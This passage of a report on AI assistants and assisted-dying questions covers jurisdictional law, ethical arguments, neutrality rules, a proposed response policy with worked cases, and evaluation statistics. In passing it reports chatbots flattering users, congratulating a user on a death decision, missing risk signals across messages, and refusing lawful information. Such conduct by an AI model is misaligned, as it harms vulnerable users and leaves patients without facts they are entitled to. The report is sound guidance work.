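Asking the user where she lives is more accurate than any of the automatic signals, and it lets her decide how much to reveal. The legal risk is about the same as for explaining the law everywhere. But "Where are you?", straight after "I want to die", sounds like the start of a call to the police, and she may close the app. Wang and Suresh also point out that repeated questions burden newcomers who don't know the local terms. The assistant can avoid much of this by first giving a short general answer and then explaining why location matters: "The rules depend on where you live. Which country is that, and which state or province?" It doesn't need a street address. Testers have to write conversations with at least two turns, including some in which the user ignores the question.

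An assistant should probably explain the law everywhere and ask which place the question concerns when the details depend on it. It can use the detected location to choose a helpline, since a quick guess is better than no number. It can also use that location to make an assumption openly, such as "If you live in Western Australia...". Wang and Suresh recommend much the same, with the assumed place stated at the beginning of the reply.

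### The same question in Perth, Warsaw and Toronto

Suppose three women with advanced cancer each type, in English, "Can a doctor help me die, and who do I ask?"

| Design | Perth | Warsaw | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold everywhere | Sympathy and a helpline | Sympathy and a helpline | Sympathy and a helpline |
| Explain everywhere | A summary of laws by place, including Western Australia's | The same summary, including Poland's ban | The same summary, including Canada's law |
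| Detect location | Western Australia's rules and the state's service | Polish law and palliative care only | Canada's rules and Ontario's care coordination service |
| Ask | A general answer, then Western Australia's rules | A general answer, then Polish law, with other countries' laws if she asks | A general answer, then Canada's rules and Ontario's service |

Eligibility rules differ even between the two places where assisted dying is lawful. Western Australia requires a cancer patient to be likely to die within six months and to have lived in the state for at least a year. Canada sets no limit on life expectancy. If the three women all have about eight months to live, the one in Toronto may qualify now, while the one in Perth will probably have to wait.

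Poland punishes both helping with a suicide and killing someone at their own request out of compassion. The woman in Warsaw therefore needs to hear that no doctor can lawfully do what she asks and that a relative who helped her could be prosecuted. She also needs to know what palliative care can offer. If an assistant refuses to discuss the subject in a country that bans assisted dying, a husband could help his wife die without knowing that he is committing a serious crime, even though restrictive rules look safest in those countries.

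If the woman in Warsaw is the visitor from Toronto, an assistant that relies on her detected location will confidently and wrongly tell her that she doesn't qualify for assisted dying. If it asks where she lives, it can tell her that she may qualify at home, provided she still has public health coverage. The Polish emergency number is right for her in either case. The separate question about suicidal thoughts is also the same in all three cities.

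### Travelling abroad to die

If the woman in Warsaw does live there, she may ask about Switzerland next. An assistant can tell her that the Swiss associations that accept foreigners set their own conditions. It should be careful about other countries whose laws seem to allow foreigners. The Dutch statute has no residence rule, but a doctor who has never met her will find it hard to judge whether her suffering meets the legal test.

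She may not realise that most of the legal risk falls on other people. In England, for example, a husband who books the flights and goes with her may commit an offence through what he does before they leave. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, went to court to find out whether prosecutors would charge her husband if he took her abroad to die. In 2009 the House of Lords ordered the Director of Public Prosecutions to publish the factors that would guide such a decision. A couple can now see which factors would count for and against prosecuting him, but nobody can promise him immunity in advance. Prosecutions of relatives are rare, but a police investigation soon after a death can itself be hard on them.

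The assistant should not assume that English practice applies in Warsaw. Arranging the journey in Poland could fall under the Polish offence even if the death is lawful in Switzerland, so her family should ask a Polish criminal lawyer before booking anything. The assistant can suggest this without taking a side on legalisation. Campaigners for legalisation argue that people who travel must go while they are still well enough, and so die earlier than they would if assisted dying were legal at home. Opponents reply that a small number of journeys does not justify changing a law that protects everyone else.

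### When the law has changed since training

All of this assumes that the assistant's information about the law is current. *Assisted death in eating disorders* counts ten American states and one district with assisted dying as of April 2024. *Medical Aid in Dying* counts twelve jurisdictions, because Delaware joined in 2025. Illinois and New York have since brought the total to fourteen. A model trained on all three figures may repeat any of them.

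An assistant may also present an outdated rule as current law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions that depended on amendments passed after their training ended. Without search, ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right about 40% of the time, though many of the questions were yes-or-no, and guessing would have got half of those right. Its legal reasoning was never right. The models mostly applied the old provision and rarely expressed any doubt.

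AI assistants may be less accurate about smaller legal systems. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of late 2024 the same 100 everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, counting small slips such as a wrong subsection. Every answer that cited the New South Wales tenancy statute contained an error, compared with 39% of those citing Australia's federal employment law. Today's models are far better, but assisted dying in Australia is also a matter of state law, so a company should not assume that an assistant that does well on California law will do as well on Western Australia's. When Curran and colleagues repeated a question, answers that changed were much more likely to be wrong. A company could therefore make the assistant search,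 or say it is unsure, whenever its answers to the same question differ.

Live search can find news such as the defeat of the English bill in September, but it can also find an authoritative-looking June 2025 story about the Commons passing the earlier bill. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes experiments by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the material made clear when the old evidence stopped applying. Many legal search systems make the problem worse by not filtering by date, according to *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026).

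Finding the official text may not be enough either, because legislatures often amend a law in pieces. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* also cites a test in which models had to apply amendments to a statute and produce the new wording. They got it exactly right 50% of the time for a single amendment and 21% of the time for a chain of them. Canada's exclusion for mental illness involves such a chain, since Parliament has extended it twice. In France, the problem is that the text of the new law does not show whether the government has issued the decrees that doctors are waiting for.

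A company can avoid most of these errors by keeping a short summary of the law for each place and having the assistant consult it before searching more widely. Each summary should record when someone last checked it and when the law is next due to change, which for Canada is 17 March 2027. If nobody has updated the Canadian summary by the morning of 18 March, the assistant should stop relying on it.

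## Answering when the user asks whether assisted dying is right

A woman in Toronto can learn from an accurate summary of Canadian law that she qualifies for assisted dying, but not whether going ahead would be wrong. The users who ask assistants whether assisted dying is wrong range from students with an essay due to people who have already chosen a date for their death.

### Autonomy, suffering and the right to refuse treatment

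Before the US Supreme Court's 1997 rulings on assisted suicide, six American philosophers who disagreed about politics, including John Rawls and Robert Nozick, presented the Court with an argument from autonomy. They said that how a person dies expresses her convictions about why life matters, so a government shouldn't make her die according to someone else's convictions. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan had objected in 1992 that an assisted death is never one person's private act, because the helper needs a justification too. If the patient's wish were enough to justify helping, a healthy man with a broken heart would have the same claim to assistance. Supporters answer that they require both a free request and serious suffering, much as surgery requires both consent and a medical reason.

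Palliative care relieves most pain but not all, and supporters of assisted dying think making a patient wait for death once treatment has failed is cruel. Opponents reply that sedation is available and that pain is not the usual motive. In Oregon's annual reports, doctors list loss of autonomy as a concern for about nine in ten patients who die under the law, and pain or fear of pain for about three in ten. Supporters take the same figures as evidence that people suffer from more than pain.

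A third argument compares assisted dying with refusing treatment. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He imagined two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. One kills his cousin. The other wants his cousin dead too, finds him in danger, and does nothing, though he could easily save him. Few people think the second man behaved better. If the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter there, it is hard to see why a doctor may switch off a ventilator at a patient's request but may not give her a quicker death.

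The US Supreme Court rejected the comparison between assisted suicide and refusing treatment in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), reasoning that a patient who refuses treatment dies of her disease, and that her doctor may intend only to respect her wishes. Defenders of Rachels point out that some patients refuse a ventilator because they want to die, and that the law allows this.

### Sanctity of life, medicine and pressure

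On the sanctity-of-life view, which has religious and secular versions, illness cannot reduce the worth of a human life, so it is wrong to end an innocent person's life intentionally, even if she asks. Defenders such as the legal scholar John Keown accept that doctors need not always prolong life, and that a patient may refuse treatment that is futile or too burdensome, as long as nobody aims at her death. Ronald Dworkin, one of the six philosophers, replied in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that many people who want an assisted death also hold life sacred, and think a long, unwanted decline would dishonour it. Opponents of assisted dying object that this makes the worth of a life depend on how well it is going.

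Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, argues that medicine exists to heal, and that patients can't fully trust a healer who is also willing to kill. Supporters reply that comforting people who can't be cured is also one of medicine's aims. They add that a country can keep most of the process outside hospitals, as Switzerland does.

Some opponents of legalisation accept that an assisted death can be right in a particular case. The members of New York's Task Force on Life and the Law disagreed about the ethics of individual cases, but in 1994 they unanimously opposed changing the law because they thought the risks would fall most heavily on people who were old, poor, disabled or without good medical care. In 1992, the philosopher David Velleman argued that offering a patient an assisted death can harm her even if she declines, because staying alive becomes a choice she may have to justify.

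In 2007, Battin and colleagues looked for signs of such pressure in Oregon and the Netherlands. They found a raised rate of assisted death only among people with AIDS, and not among older, poorer or physically disabled people. This is good evidence against large-scale abuse under those laws at that time. It can't show why any one person asked, though, and Oregon's doctors report that around four in ten patients were concerned about being a burden. In 2025 the UN committee on disability rights urged Canada to repeal its second track.

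That track is also the opponents' main example of widening eligibility. They argue that once a law is based on choice and suffering, restricting it to people who are dying looks arbitrary, and courts or parliaments will remove the restriction. The House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee reported in 2024 that places whose laws began by requiring terminal illness had not replaced that requirement with unbearable suffering. This finding supports defenders of laws like Oregon's, but it gives much less support to laws that began with suffering as the criterion, some of which have widened.

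### What the public thinks

Between 2017 and 2020, the World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries whether various acts could be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1 and reported an average of −0.43 for euthanasia, or about 3.6 on the original scale. Of the 19 subjects, only sex before marriage and homosexuality divided countries more than euthanasia, which had a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points out of 10. The true average for euthanasia is probably a little higher, because the paper counted "don't know" as 0 on a scale that starts at 1.

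Votes give a clearer picture of individual places, although each asked about a specific proposal.

| Place and date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington state, 2008 | Legalise assisted dying for the terminally ill | 58% in favour |
| Canton of Zurich, 2011 | Ban assisted suicide | 85% against the ban |
| Massachusetts, 2012 | Legalise assisted dying for the terminally ill | 51% against |
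| New Zealand, 2020 | Bring the End of Life Choice Act into force | 65% in favour |
| Slovenia, June 2024 | Advisory vote on legalisation | 55% in favour |
| Slovenia, November 2025 | Keep the law that parliament had passed | 53% against |

People can also support a law permitting something they think is wrong. In Gallup's 2024 polls, about two-thirds of Americans thought doctors should be allowed to assist the suicide of a terminally ill patient who asked, but only 53% called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable. An assistant that cites a poll about legalisation therefore hasn't answered a user who asks whether assisted dying is wrong.

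### How models have answered

In 2024 the European Public Health Alliance (EPHA), a campaigning network, asked Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether humans have the right to die on their own terms. According to EPHA's *Complete set of public health dilemmas and responses*, all three said yes and none gave the case against. Claude added safeguards and said it would not encourage anyone to end their life. Llama 2 made the right depend only on not harming others, so its answer would cover a healthy person in crisis.

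Those answers are now out of date, and they were weak evidence even at the time. The prompt required each model to take a clear moral stance, and the published set contains one answer from each. EPHA warned that the answers might change on a second try and that models tend to agree with the person asking.

Mohammadi and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences such as "In the United States euthanasia is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". They repeated this for other countries and pairs of words. Scores for euthanasia ranged from −0.12 for a small Qwen model to 0.71 for a small BLOOM model, all above the survey's −0.43, and varied far less between countries than the survey's did. But the models also overstated the acceptability of most other subjects, so the result doesn't show a bias specific to euthanasia. The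 models were also tiny by current standards, and the study measured the probability of sentences rather than replies to users.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) uses more recent models to test whether a language carries traces of the institutions its speakers live with. If so, a model might tolerate bribery more readily in Bengali than in Danish. Six leading models gave 48,128 ratings in nine languages. When the questions named the institutional problem openly, none of the five hypotheses held up. Differences between languages were no larger for bribery or tax evasion than for ordinary personal dilemmas. This doesn't mean the models answered identically in every language.

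In a second study, Powdthavee removed the telltale words and left the situation ambiguous. Answers then varied more between languages than they did for the personal dilemmas, but the main planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit wording, was not statistically significant. The scenarios cover topics like corruption and nepotism, so they are only indirect evidence about assisted dying. Still, a company that tests "Is euthanasia wrong?" in nine languages could miss differences that appear when a daughter describes her father's request without using that word.

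No published test appears to have asked the current leading models whether assisted dying is right. The closest test is The Stochastic Parrot's *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics* (2026), which comes from a largely automated website, so its results need repeating. It made 22 models choose between options in moral dilemmas, then retested eight of the models four more times on three of the dilemmas. GPT-6 Luna first refused to kill one person to save five, but gave the opposite answer in all four repeats. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the models that stayed consistent.

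### Company rules on neutrality

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example of a question the assistant should generally answer by describing the laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. By contrast, the assistant should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. On euthanasia, it should present the strongest arguments for each position, and give each position space according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence is. OpenAI doesn't explain whose acceptance counts, though a Dutch reader and a Polish reader would divide the space very differently.

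Neutrality is only a default. A user can ask for an argument from one side, and a business building on the model can give it a viewpoint that the user may not know about. A right-to-die society or a religious hospital could therefore run an assistant that argues for the organization's position. Patients using such an assistant ought to be told whose view they are reading.

OpenAI kept objectivity as the default in its October 2026 revision, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can still request a viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one a user would like. This limit matters because the revision also adds a subsection on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want, as Newsroom America reports. An assistant that remembers that a user attends a Catholic church shouldn't give her a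 Catholic answer unless she asks for one. A reviewer should check whether the euthanasia example is still in the new edition.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written for the company's general-access models, similarly says that Claude should "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions" (quoted in learntechmaury, *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). Assisted dying is plainly a political question when MPs are voting on it, but much less clearly so when a patient is asking about herself.

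### Four ways to answer

Suppose the woman in Toronto, whose request two clinicians have approved, writes, "Is it wrong of me to do this?", and a student in Leeds with an essay due on Friday asks whether assisted dying is wrong.

An assistant that refuses to discuss assisted dying is no use to the student. OpenAI regards such a refusal as an agenda in itself because it supports the status quo. Refusals may also be uneven. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) tested open models on statements about subjects such as surrogacy and disability rights in five languages, and found that refusals differed between models and were more common in English. The woman in Toronto asked whether she was doing wrong, so she might take a refusal as disapproval. The assistant can decline to give a verdict and still talk to her, as British doctors do.

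The student needs a summary of the range of reasonable views, with each argument in its strongest form, the best reply to it, and some names to look up. The same summary could sway the woman in Toronto, even if it gives both sides equal space. The last argument she reads may stay with her, and she may take a paragraph about pressure on families to mean that she is a burden. Velleman's point also applies, because an assistant that lists reasons for and against dying invites her to justify being alive.

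Chatbots can shift people's moral judgements, though nobody seems to have measured this effect in dying patients. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced participants' judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it did so.

There is a respectable argument for reflecting the majority view of the user's country, since a company in California has no obvious right to tell Poles what to think about death. But Slovenia's majority changed sides in seventeen months, and an assistant following it would have reversed its moral advice without any new moral argument. Models may also misstate the local majority's view. Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and colleagues in which even Chinese models, prompted in Mandarin, expressed values closer to those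 of Western populations than Chinese ones.

Answering with the local majority's view can also silence minorities. The assistant would tell a Dutch Catholic who believes euthanasia is wrong, or a secular Pole who believes it is right, that their country disagrees with them. If millions of people get the same answer, dissent may seem rarer than it is. The assistant can avoid this by reporting a survey as a fact about opinion, with its date and wording, and also explaining the minority's reasons. That would help the student, but the woman in Toronto gains little from learning what most Canadians think unless she asks.

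If the assistant gave its own view with reasons, the student could challenge the reasoning, whereas he may never notice a bias hidden in a supposedly balanced summary. But one model's view would reach an enormous number of people, and it might change with the language of the question or even when the same question is asked again. To the woman in Toronto, "No, it isn't wrong" could sound like encouragement and "Yes, it is" like condemnation, and either answer would be based on only a few messages from her.

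### Whether a balanced answer can be neutral

Supporters and opponents of assisted dying both have reason to think that a balanced answer favours the other side. Opponents can object that "It's a personal choice" assumes much of what the argument from autonomy is meant to prove, even though it sounds neutral. Lawfare describes Anthropic's constitution as built on Western values such as privacy and self-determination, though the constitution also prescribes reticence on contested questions. An assistant trained on it could avoid taking sides and still treat individual choice as the natural starting point. Supporters can complain that constant warnings about coercion make every request seem suspect, and that even-handedness leaves a ban in place.

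People also disagree about whether the question even has two reasonable sides. Someone who regards euthanasia as unjustified killing may want an assistant to condemn it plainly, as it does some other acts. OpenAI accepts that its principle may leave the assistant neutral on matters that some people find morally wrong.

No wording will satisfy everyone, but a committed supporter and a committed opponent of assisted dying should each be able to recognise their own argument in the answer, stated as they would state it. A company should aim for this more modest goal instead of perfect neutrality. The assistant should use phrases such as "death with dignity" or "killing the vulnerable" only when quoting the people who use them.

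### When the question is about the user's own death

The assistant should first ask the woman in Toronto what makes her wonder whether assisted dying is wrong. If she is afraid that God will condemn her, the assistant can explain what her tradition teaches, including any disagreement within it, and suggest talking to a chaplain. If she thinks she is too much of a burden on her family, both supporters and opponents of assisted dying would want her clinicians to know. The assistant can also remind her that she can withdraw her request at any time. If she then wants to hear the wider arguments, the assistant should give them to her.

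The user in Toronto may press for a verdict. For a user who demands that the assistant pick a side in a debate, OpenAI offers a joke reply in which the assistant flips an imaginary coin, which would be appalling here. A much better example in the same document has a user ask whether to leave her boyfriend. The assistant replies that only she can decide, then asks what has changed. With the Toronto user, the assistant could truthfully add that it doesn't know her well enough to judge, and that its answer might be different tomorrow.

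"Do I have a right to die?" may also come from someone who has no illness and is at immediate risk of suicide. Even an accurate summary of the autonomy argument could sound like permission to them. When the question seems personal and the user has mentioned neither an illness nor a legal process, the assistant should ask about suicidal thoughts before discussing philosophy. If the user says yes, the assistant should leave the moral debate for another day, since it is less urgent than a question about eligibility rules would be.

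## Writing the response policy and testing it

A company has to turn this law, clinical guidance and evidence into instructions a model can follow, and there is no industry standard to copy. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants in the March 2026 workshop were still asking for shared best practices even on suicide alone. The eight steps below are therefore a proposal, and a company with good reasons could change some of them.

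### The steps in order

1. Check for immediate danger. The assistant reads every message for signs that the user may act today. If it finds them, it gives the local emergency number, concentrates on the next few minutes and leaves the law for later. Interviewed by Frances (2025), in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside recommends first judging whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go. For the first group she suggests the words "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes." A company could instead put a clinician's structured questionnaire to everyone who mentions dying, but nobody can predict suicide with any certainty from such answers, and a patient looking for a form would face an interrogation.

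2. Acknowledge what the user said, in a sentence that fits her message and no one else's. Some patients would rather go straight to the facts. But the BMA puts listening and acknowledgement at the top of its advice to doctors, and one sentence costs an impatient reader very little. The sentence should neither approve nor disapprove. The "Congratulations!" that The Queenslander reported is an extreme failure, and "That's a brave decision" is a milder version of it.

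3. Ask what is prompting the question if the risk is unclear. A user who writes about her own death gets one direct question about suicidal thoughts, usually at the end of a reply that has already answered her. The assistant asks first, and saves the law for its next message, when a user seems distressed and has mentioned neither a physical illness nor a legal process. A company could ask everyone, which would annoy students, or no one, which would miss people in danger. An unneeded question does little harm, so the threshold for asking should be low.

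4. State the law for the user's place, with the date when someone last checked it. If the assistant doesn't know the place, it gives a short general answer and asks for the country and state. A company's lawyers may prefer "Laws vary, so please consult a professional", which is always true. But a wife who reads that sentence still doesn't know that helping her husband die could be a crime.

5. Name palliative care and the official or clinical route. Where assisted dying is lawful, the route is the public service or doctor that takes requests. Elsewhere it is the user's own doctor or a palliative care team. The assistant could answer only the question asked, since a patient who has made up her mind may hear "palliative care" as an attempt to change it. One neutral sentence seems worth that risk, because some people ask for an assisted death without knowing what else a doctor could do. If she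 has already mentioned her palliative team, the assistant leaves the sentence out.

6. Withhold method information everywhere. There is a case for an exception when a patient has an approved request, because her clinician will tell her the same things. But the assistant can't verify the approval, and a patient who has it already has someone to ask. Whiteside counts reducing access to a person's preferred method among the most effective forms of suicide prevention. The assistant should say openly what it is leaving out and who can answer.

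7. Offer a helpline only where it fits, which means when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, answers yes to the question about them, or is distressed and wants to talk to someone. Adding a number to every reply would be legally safer in some American states, and operators there must still make every referral the law requires. Harris, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support*, writing for an advisory board of people with lived experience, suggest considering a banner or footer link that users can see without raising the subject. A footer link would work well alongside this step, because everyone sees it and nobody has to read it as a judgement on her message.

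8. Stay in the conversation. After giving a number, the assistant keeps replying, and it can help the user decide whom to call and what to say first. The main alternative is to show the number and end the chat, which Saltz and Leibowicz consider inadequate by clinical standards. They cite a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues in which an open model invited further conversation less often as users gave more signs of risk. The drawback of staying is that a lonely user may come to rely on the assistant, so it should steer him towards other people more firmly as his distress rises.

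Most replies need only some of these steps. A student with an essay due needs the law, its date and perhaps the main arguments.

### Six cases

A policy should include worked cases, because a rule such as "offer a helpline where it fits" leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

The woman in Perth says her doctors have given her four months to live and asks how to apply for voluntary assisted dying. A good reply might be: "I'm sorry you've had that news. As of December 2026, Western Australia accepts adults with cancer who will probably die within six months and have lived in the state for at least a year, among other conditions. You start by asking a doctor in person, and the state's voluntary assisted dying service can help you find one. You can have palliative care at the same time. Apart from applying, have you been thinking about ending your life yourself?" It would be too restrictive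 to offer only sympathy and a helpline number, and too permissive to tell her she is making the right choice or to describe the final act.

If the same woman lived in Manchester, a good reply would be, "No doctor in England can lawfully help you die, and MPs rejected a bill to change that in September 2026. Anyone who helps you, including your family, could be committing a crime. You can refuse treatment you don't want, and a palliative care team can help with pain and breathlessness. This may be hard to read, so may I ask whether you're having thoughts of ending your life?" An assistant that replied "I can't discuss illegal activities" would leave her husband unaware that he could be committing a crime by helping her. One that brought up Switzerland unasked and offered to draft her application for an assisted death there would be far too permissive.

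A man in Leeds writes that he has had depression for eleven years and asks which country would accept him. This is the hardest of the six cases because a true answer could tell him where to go to die. The assistant should respond to him before it answers the legal question: "Eleven years is a long time to live with this. Are you thinking about killing yourself now?" If he is in immediate danger, the rest of the answer can wait. Otherwise, it can say that most countries with assisted dying laws exclude people whose only condition is a mental illness, that a few consider them after a thorough psychiatric assessment, and that many applicants withdraw or are refused. It should also ask when someone last reviewed his treatment.

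If he says he is safe and still wants the names of those countries, the assistant can give them along with the conditions each one sets, since newspapers publish both. Some psychiatrists would want the assistant to withhold the names, and a company could defend either rule. Telling him that no country would consider him is too restrictive and false, and if a search shows him otherwise, he may stop believing the rest of the reply. Ranking countries by how readily they accept psychiatric patients is too permissive.

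If a 16-year-old in Cardiff asks whether she can get assisted dying, the assistant should tell her briefly that it isn't legal in Wales at any age, then ask what has happened and whether she is thinking about suicide. It should offer a helpline for young people and help her pick an adult to tell today. The law is another reason for strictness. The BMA reproduces a list of factors favouring prosecution in England and Wales, and the first is that the victim was under 18.

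A reply that said only "You must be 18 to use this service" would be too restrictive. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. A company with such a rule should make sure the girl gets the helpline number before she loses her account. A reply that calmly explained which countries allow assisted dying for minors, as if she were writing an essay, would be too permissive.

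Suppose a woman in Leeds asks how her father in Perth, Australia, can apply for assisted dying. She needs to know what Western Australian law requires, including that he must make the request himself and that his doctors must be satisfied that it is his own wish. The assistant can also ask how she is coping. Because she is in England, she should get legal advice before doing more than passing on public information. Refusing to answer because she isn't the patient would be too restrictive, but the assistant should not write the request in her father's name or a message urging him to make it.

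The last user, a man in Melbourne, starts by asking who can witness his request. An hour later he writes that the doctors are too slow and nobody would notice if he were gone. In a good reply, the assistant points out the change: "Earlier you were asking about witnesses. Now it sounds as if you may not be able to wait. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" The legal questions can wait until he has answered. Locking the chat or permanently refusing to discuss his application would be too restrictive.

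The permissive error is easy to miss here because the assistant could answer each message correctly as a separate legal question. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, which found that chatbots responding to teenagers often missed such "breadcrumbs" because they processed messages one at a time.

### Hospitals, companion apps and agents

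Unlike a general assistant, a hospital's tool can bring a member of staff into the conversation, which clinicians call a warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The hospital should name the person who receives these handoffs at each hour of the day, and tell patients before they start typing that staff may read what they write. In places such as New Zealand, where health workers must not raise assisted dying first, the tool should also wait for the patient to raise it.

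A companion app needs tighter limits, because users may be attached to a character whose main job is to please them. The app should drop the character when users write about their own death. It should never act out an assisted death or play a loved one who gives permission. Whiteside wants chatbots to repeat "I'm a machine" whenever suicidal thoughts come up, which would be tiresome in a hospital's tool but makes good sense in a companion app. The app can keep its account of the law short and link to an official page. It also has to make every referral that California and New York require.

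An agent that fills in forms and books travel does more than inform, so the policy should list what it may do. Where assisted dying is lawful, the agent could find the official form, explain each field and book the first appointment with a doctor. The patient should write her own reasons and sign and send the request herself. The agent should never buy anything that could be used for suicide. It should also decline to arrange travel for an assisted death from a place where helping is a crime, even though a general assistant may explain the law at the destination.

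An agent may be halfway through booking a trip when it learns that the trip is for an assisted death. It should stop, say why, and list what it has already booked, so that the user isn't left with a flight and no explanation. Agents also work for long periods without talking to anyone, so an agent should check how the user is before resuming a task she started days earlier.

### Matched prompts and long conversations

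Testers can find unequal treatment by sending the same message repeatedly and changing one detail each time. They might move the Perth woman to Warsaw, translate her question into Polish, or replace cancer with depression. If the country changes, the reply should give that country's law and official contact, but it should be just as kind and follow the same rule on methods. If only the language changes, the reply should say the same thing in that language. Testers should write down these expectations before running the test, because almost any difference looks reasonable once they have seen the replies.

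*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) provides a precedent. It describes two sets of questions that test for bias related to ethnicity, age and diagnosis, one of which uses counterfactual changes. GPT-4o gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of the questions in both sets, including on pain management and access to care. GPT-4o is an old model, but the method would still work. For assisted dying, native speakers should check every translation, because an everyday term in one language may sound clinical or accusing in another.

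Testing single messages can't reveal a failure like the one with the man in Melbourne. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source test in which one model plays a user talking to the chatbot and another model grades the conversation. It recommends running two conversations of up to 30 turns for each of 100 invented users. The grading model answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and respected the limits of an AI.

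VERA-MH would need several changes before it could test this policy. Only a tenth of its simulated users have no suicide risk, whereas most people who ask about assisted dying are probably not in crisis. When the grader finds no risk, it marks the conversation "not relevant", so a chatbot could refuse to tell a calm patient the eligibility rules with little effect on its score. The adapted test would need further questions, such as whether the reply stated the law correctly and dated it, whether it named the official route, and whether it approved or disapproved of the user's choice. VERA-MH also doesn't assess banners or pop-ups, so somebody has to test the finished product as well, or the results will miss the helpline box over the Perth woman's answer.

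Simulated users don't always write like real people. Early ones in VERA-MH wrote long, grammatical paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Axios reports that the mPACT benchmark, from the company Mpathic, instead uses longer conversations between chatbots and trained psychologists. Each of these conversations costs more, so a company could use simulated users for most conversations and people for a smaller set, including some palliative care nurses who know how dying patients write.

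### Who should grade the replies

The panel should include palliative, psychiatric and legal reviewers, from countries that allow assisted dying and countries that ban it. A psychiatrist may miss an error about Belgian law, for example, while a lawyer may not notice that a sentence would frighten a dying person.

Even reviewers with similar backgrounds disagree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations using an earlier version of VERA-MH, with three clinicians on each conversation. All six were psychologists, counsellors or family therapists at Spring Health, the company behind the test. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases. An AI judge matched the clinicians' consensus well, at 0.81. A Dutch psychiatrist,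 a Polish palliative care doctor and an Australian lawyer would probably agree less often than these clinicians did, especially about the man in Leeds.

The company should publish those splits along with the majority's verdict. If two reviewers disagree about a fact, such as a residence rule, someone can look it up. If reviewers from countries with legal assisted dying accept a reply that the others reject, the disagreement is about values, and an average score would hide it. The person who approves the policy then has to choose between the two views and give reasons.

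Human reviewers can't read everything. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a company needs fewer human reviews if it assigns fewer people to the questions on which an AI judge predicts human ratings well, and more to the rest. An AI judge can probably check whether a reply includes a date. People should grade tone and read every reply that the judge flags for information about methods. The company first needs some human ratings of every kind to know where the judge is weak.

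### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an assistant fails 1% of the time in some situation. Its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without failing is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 299 runs. So if testers see no failures in 300 runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

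With 12 jurisdictions, 6 languages and 5 situations, there are 360 combinations, or cells, and 300 runs in each makes 108,000 runs. That still wouldn't give 95% confidence about all the cells together. If every cell had a true failure rate of 1%, about 18 of the 360 would show no failures by chance. Reaching 95% confidence for all 360 at once would take about 884 runs per cell without a failure, or 318,240 in total.

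The runs also have to be independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains how related prompts reduce the value of a test. If *m* is the number of runs per group of related prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within a group, testers divide the number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If 300 runs come from sending 30 prompts ten times each, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 runs are then worth about 158 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it shows that 300 different prompts are better than 30 prompts repeated ten times each. A long conversation counts as one run however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the last.

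Repetition is still useful for judging a single prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small Llama model matched the majority result of 20 runs only 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised this to 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found little gain beyond 20 to 50 runs of the same prompt. If a prompt produces one bad reply, testers could run it 20 more times to see whether the failure is common.

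### Sampling instead of testing everything

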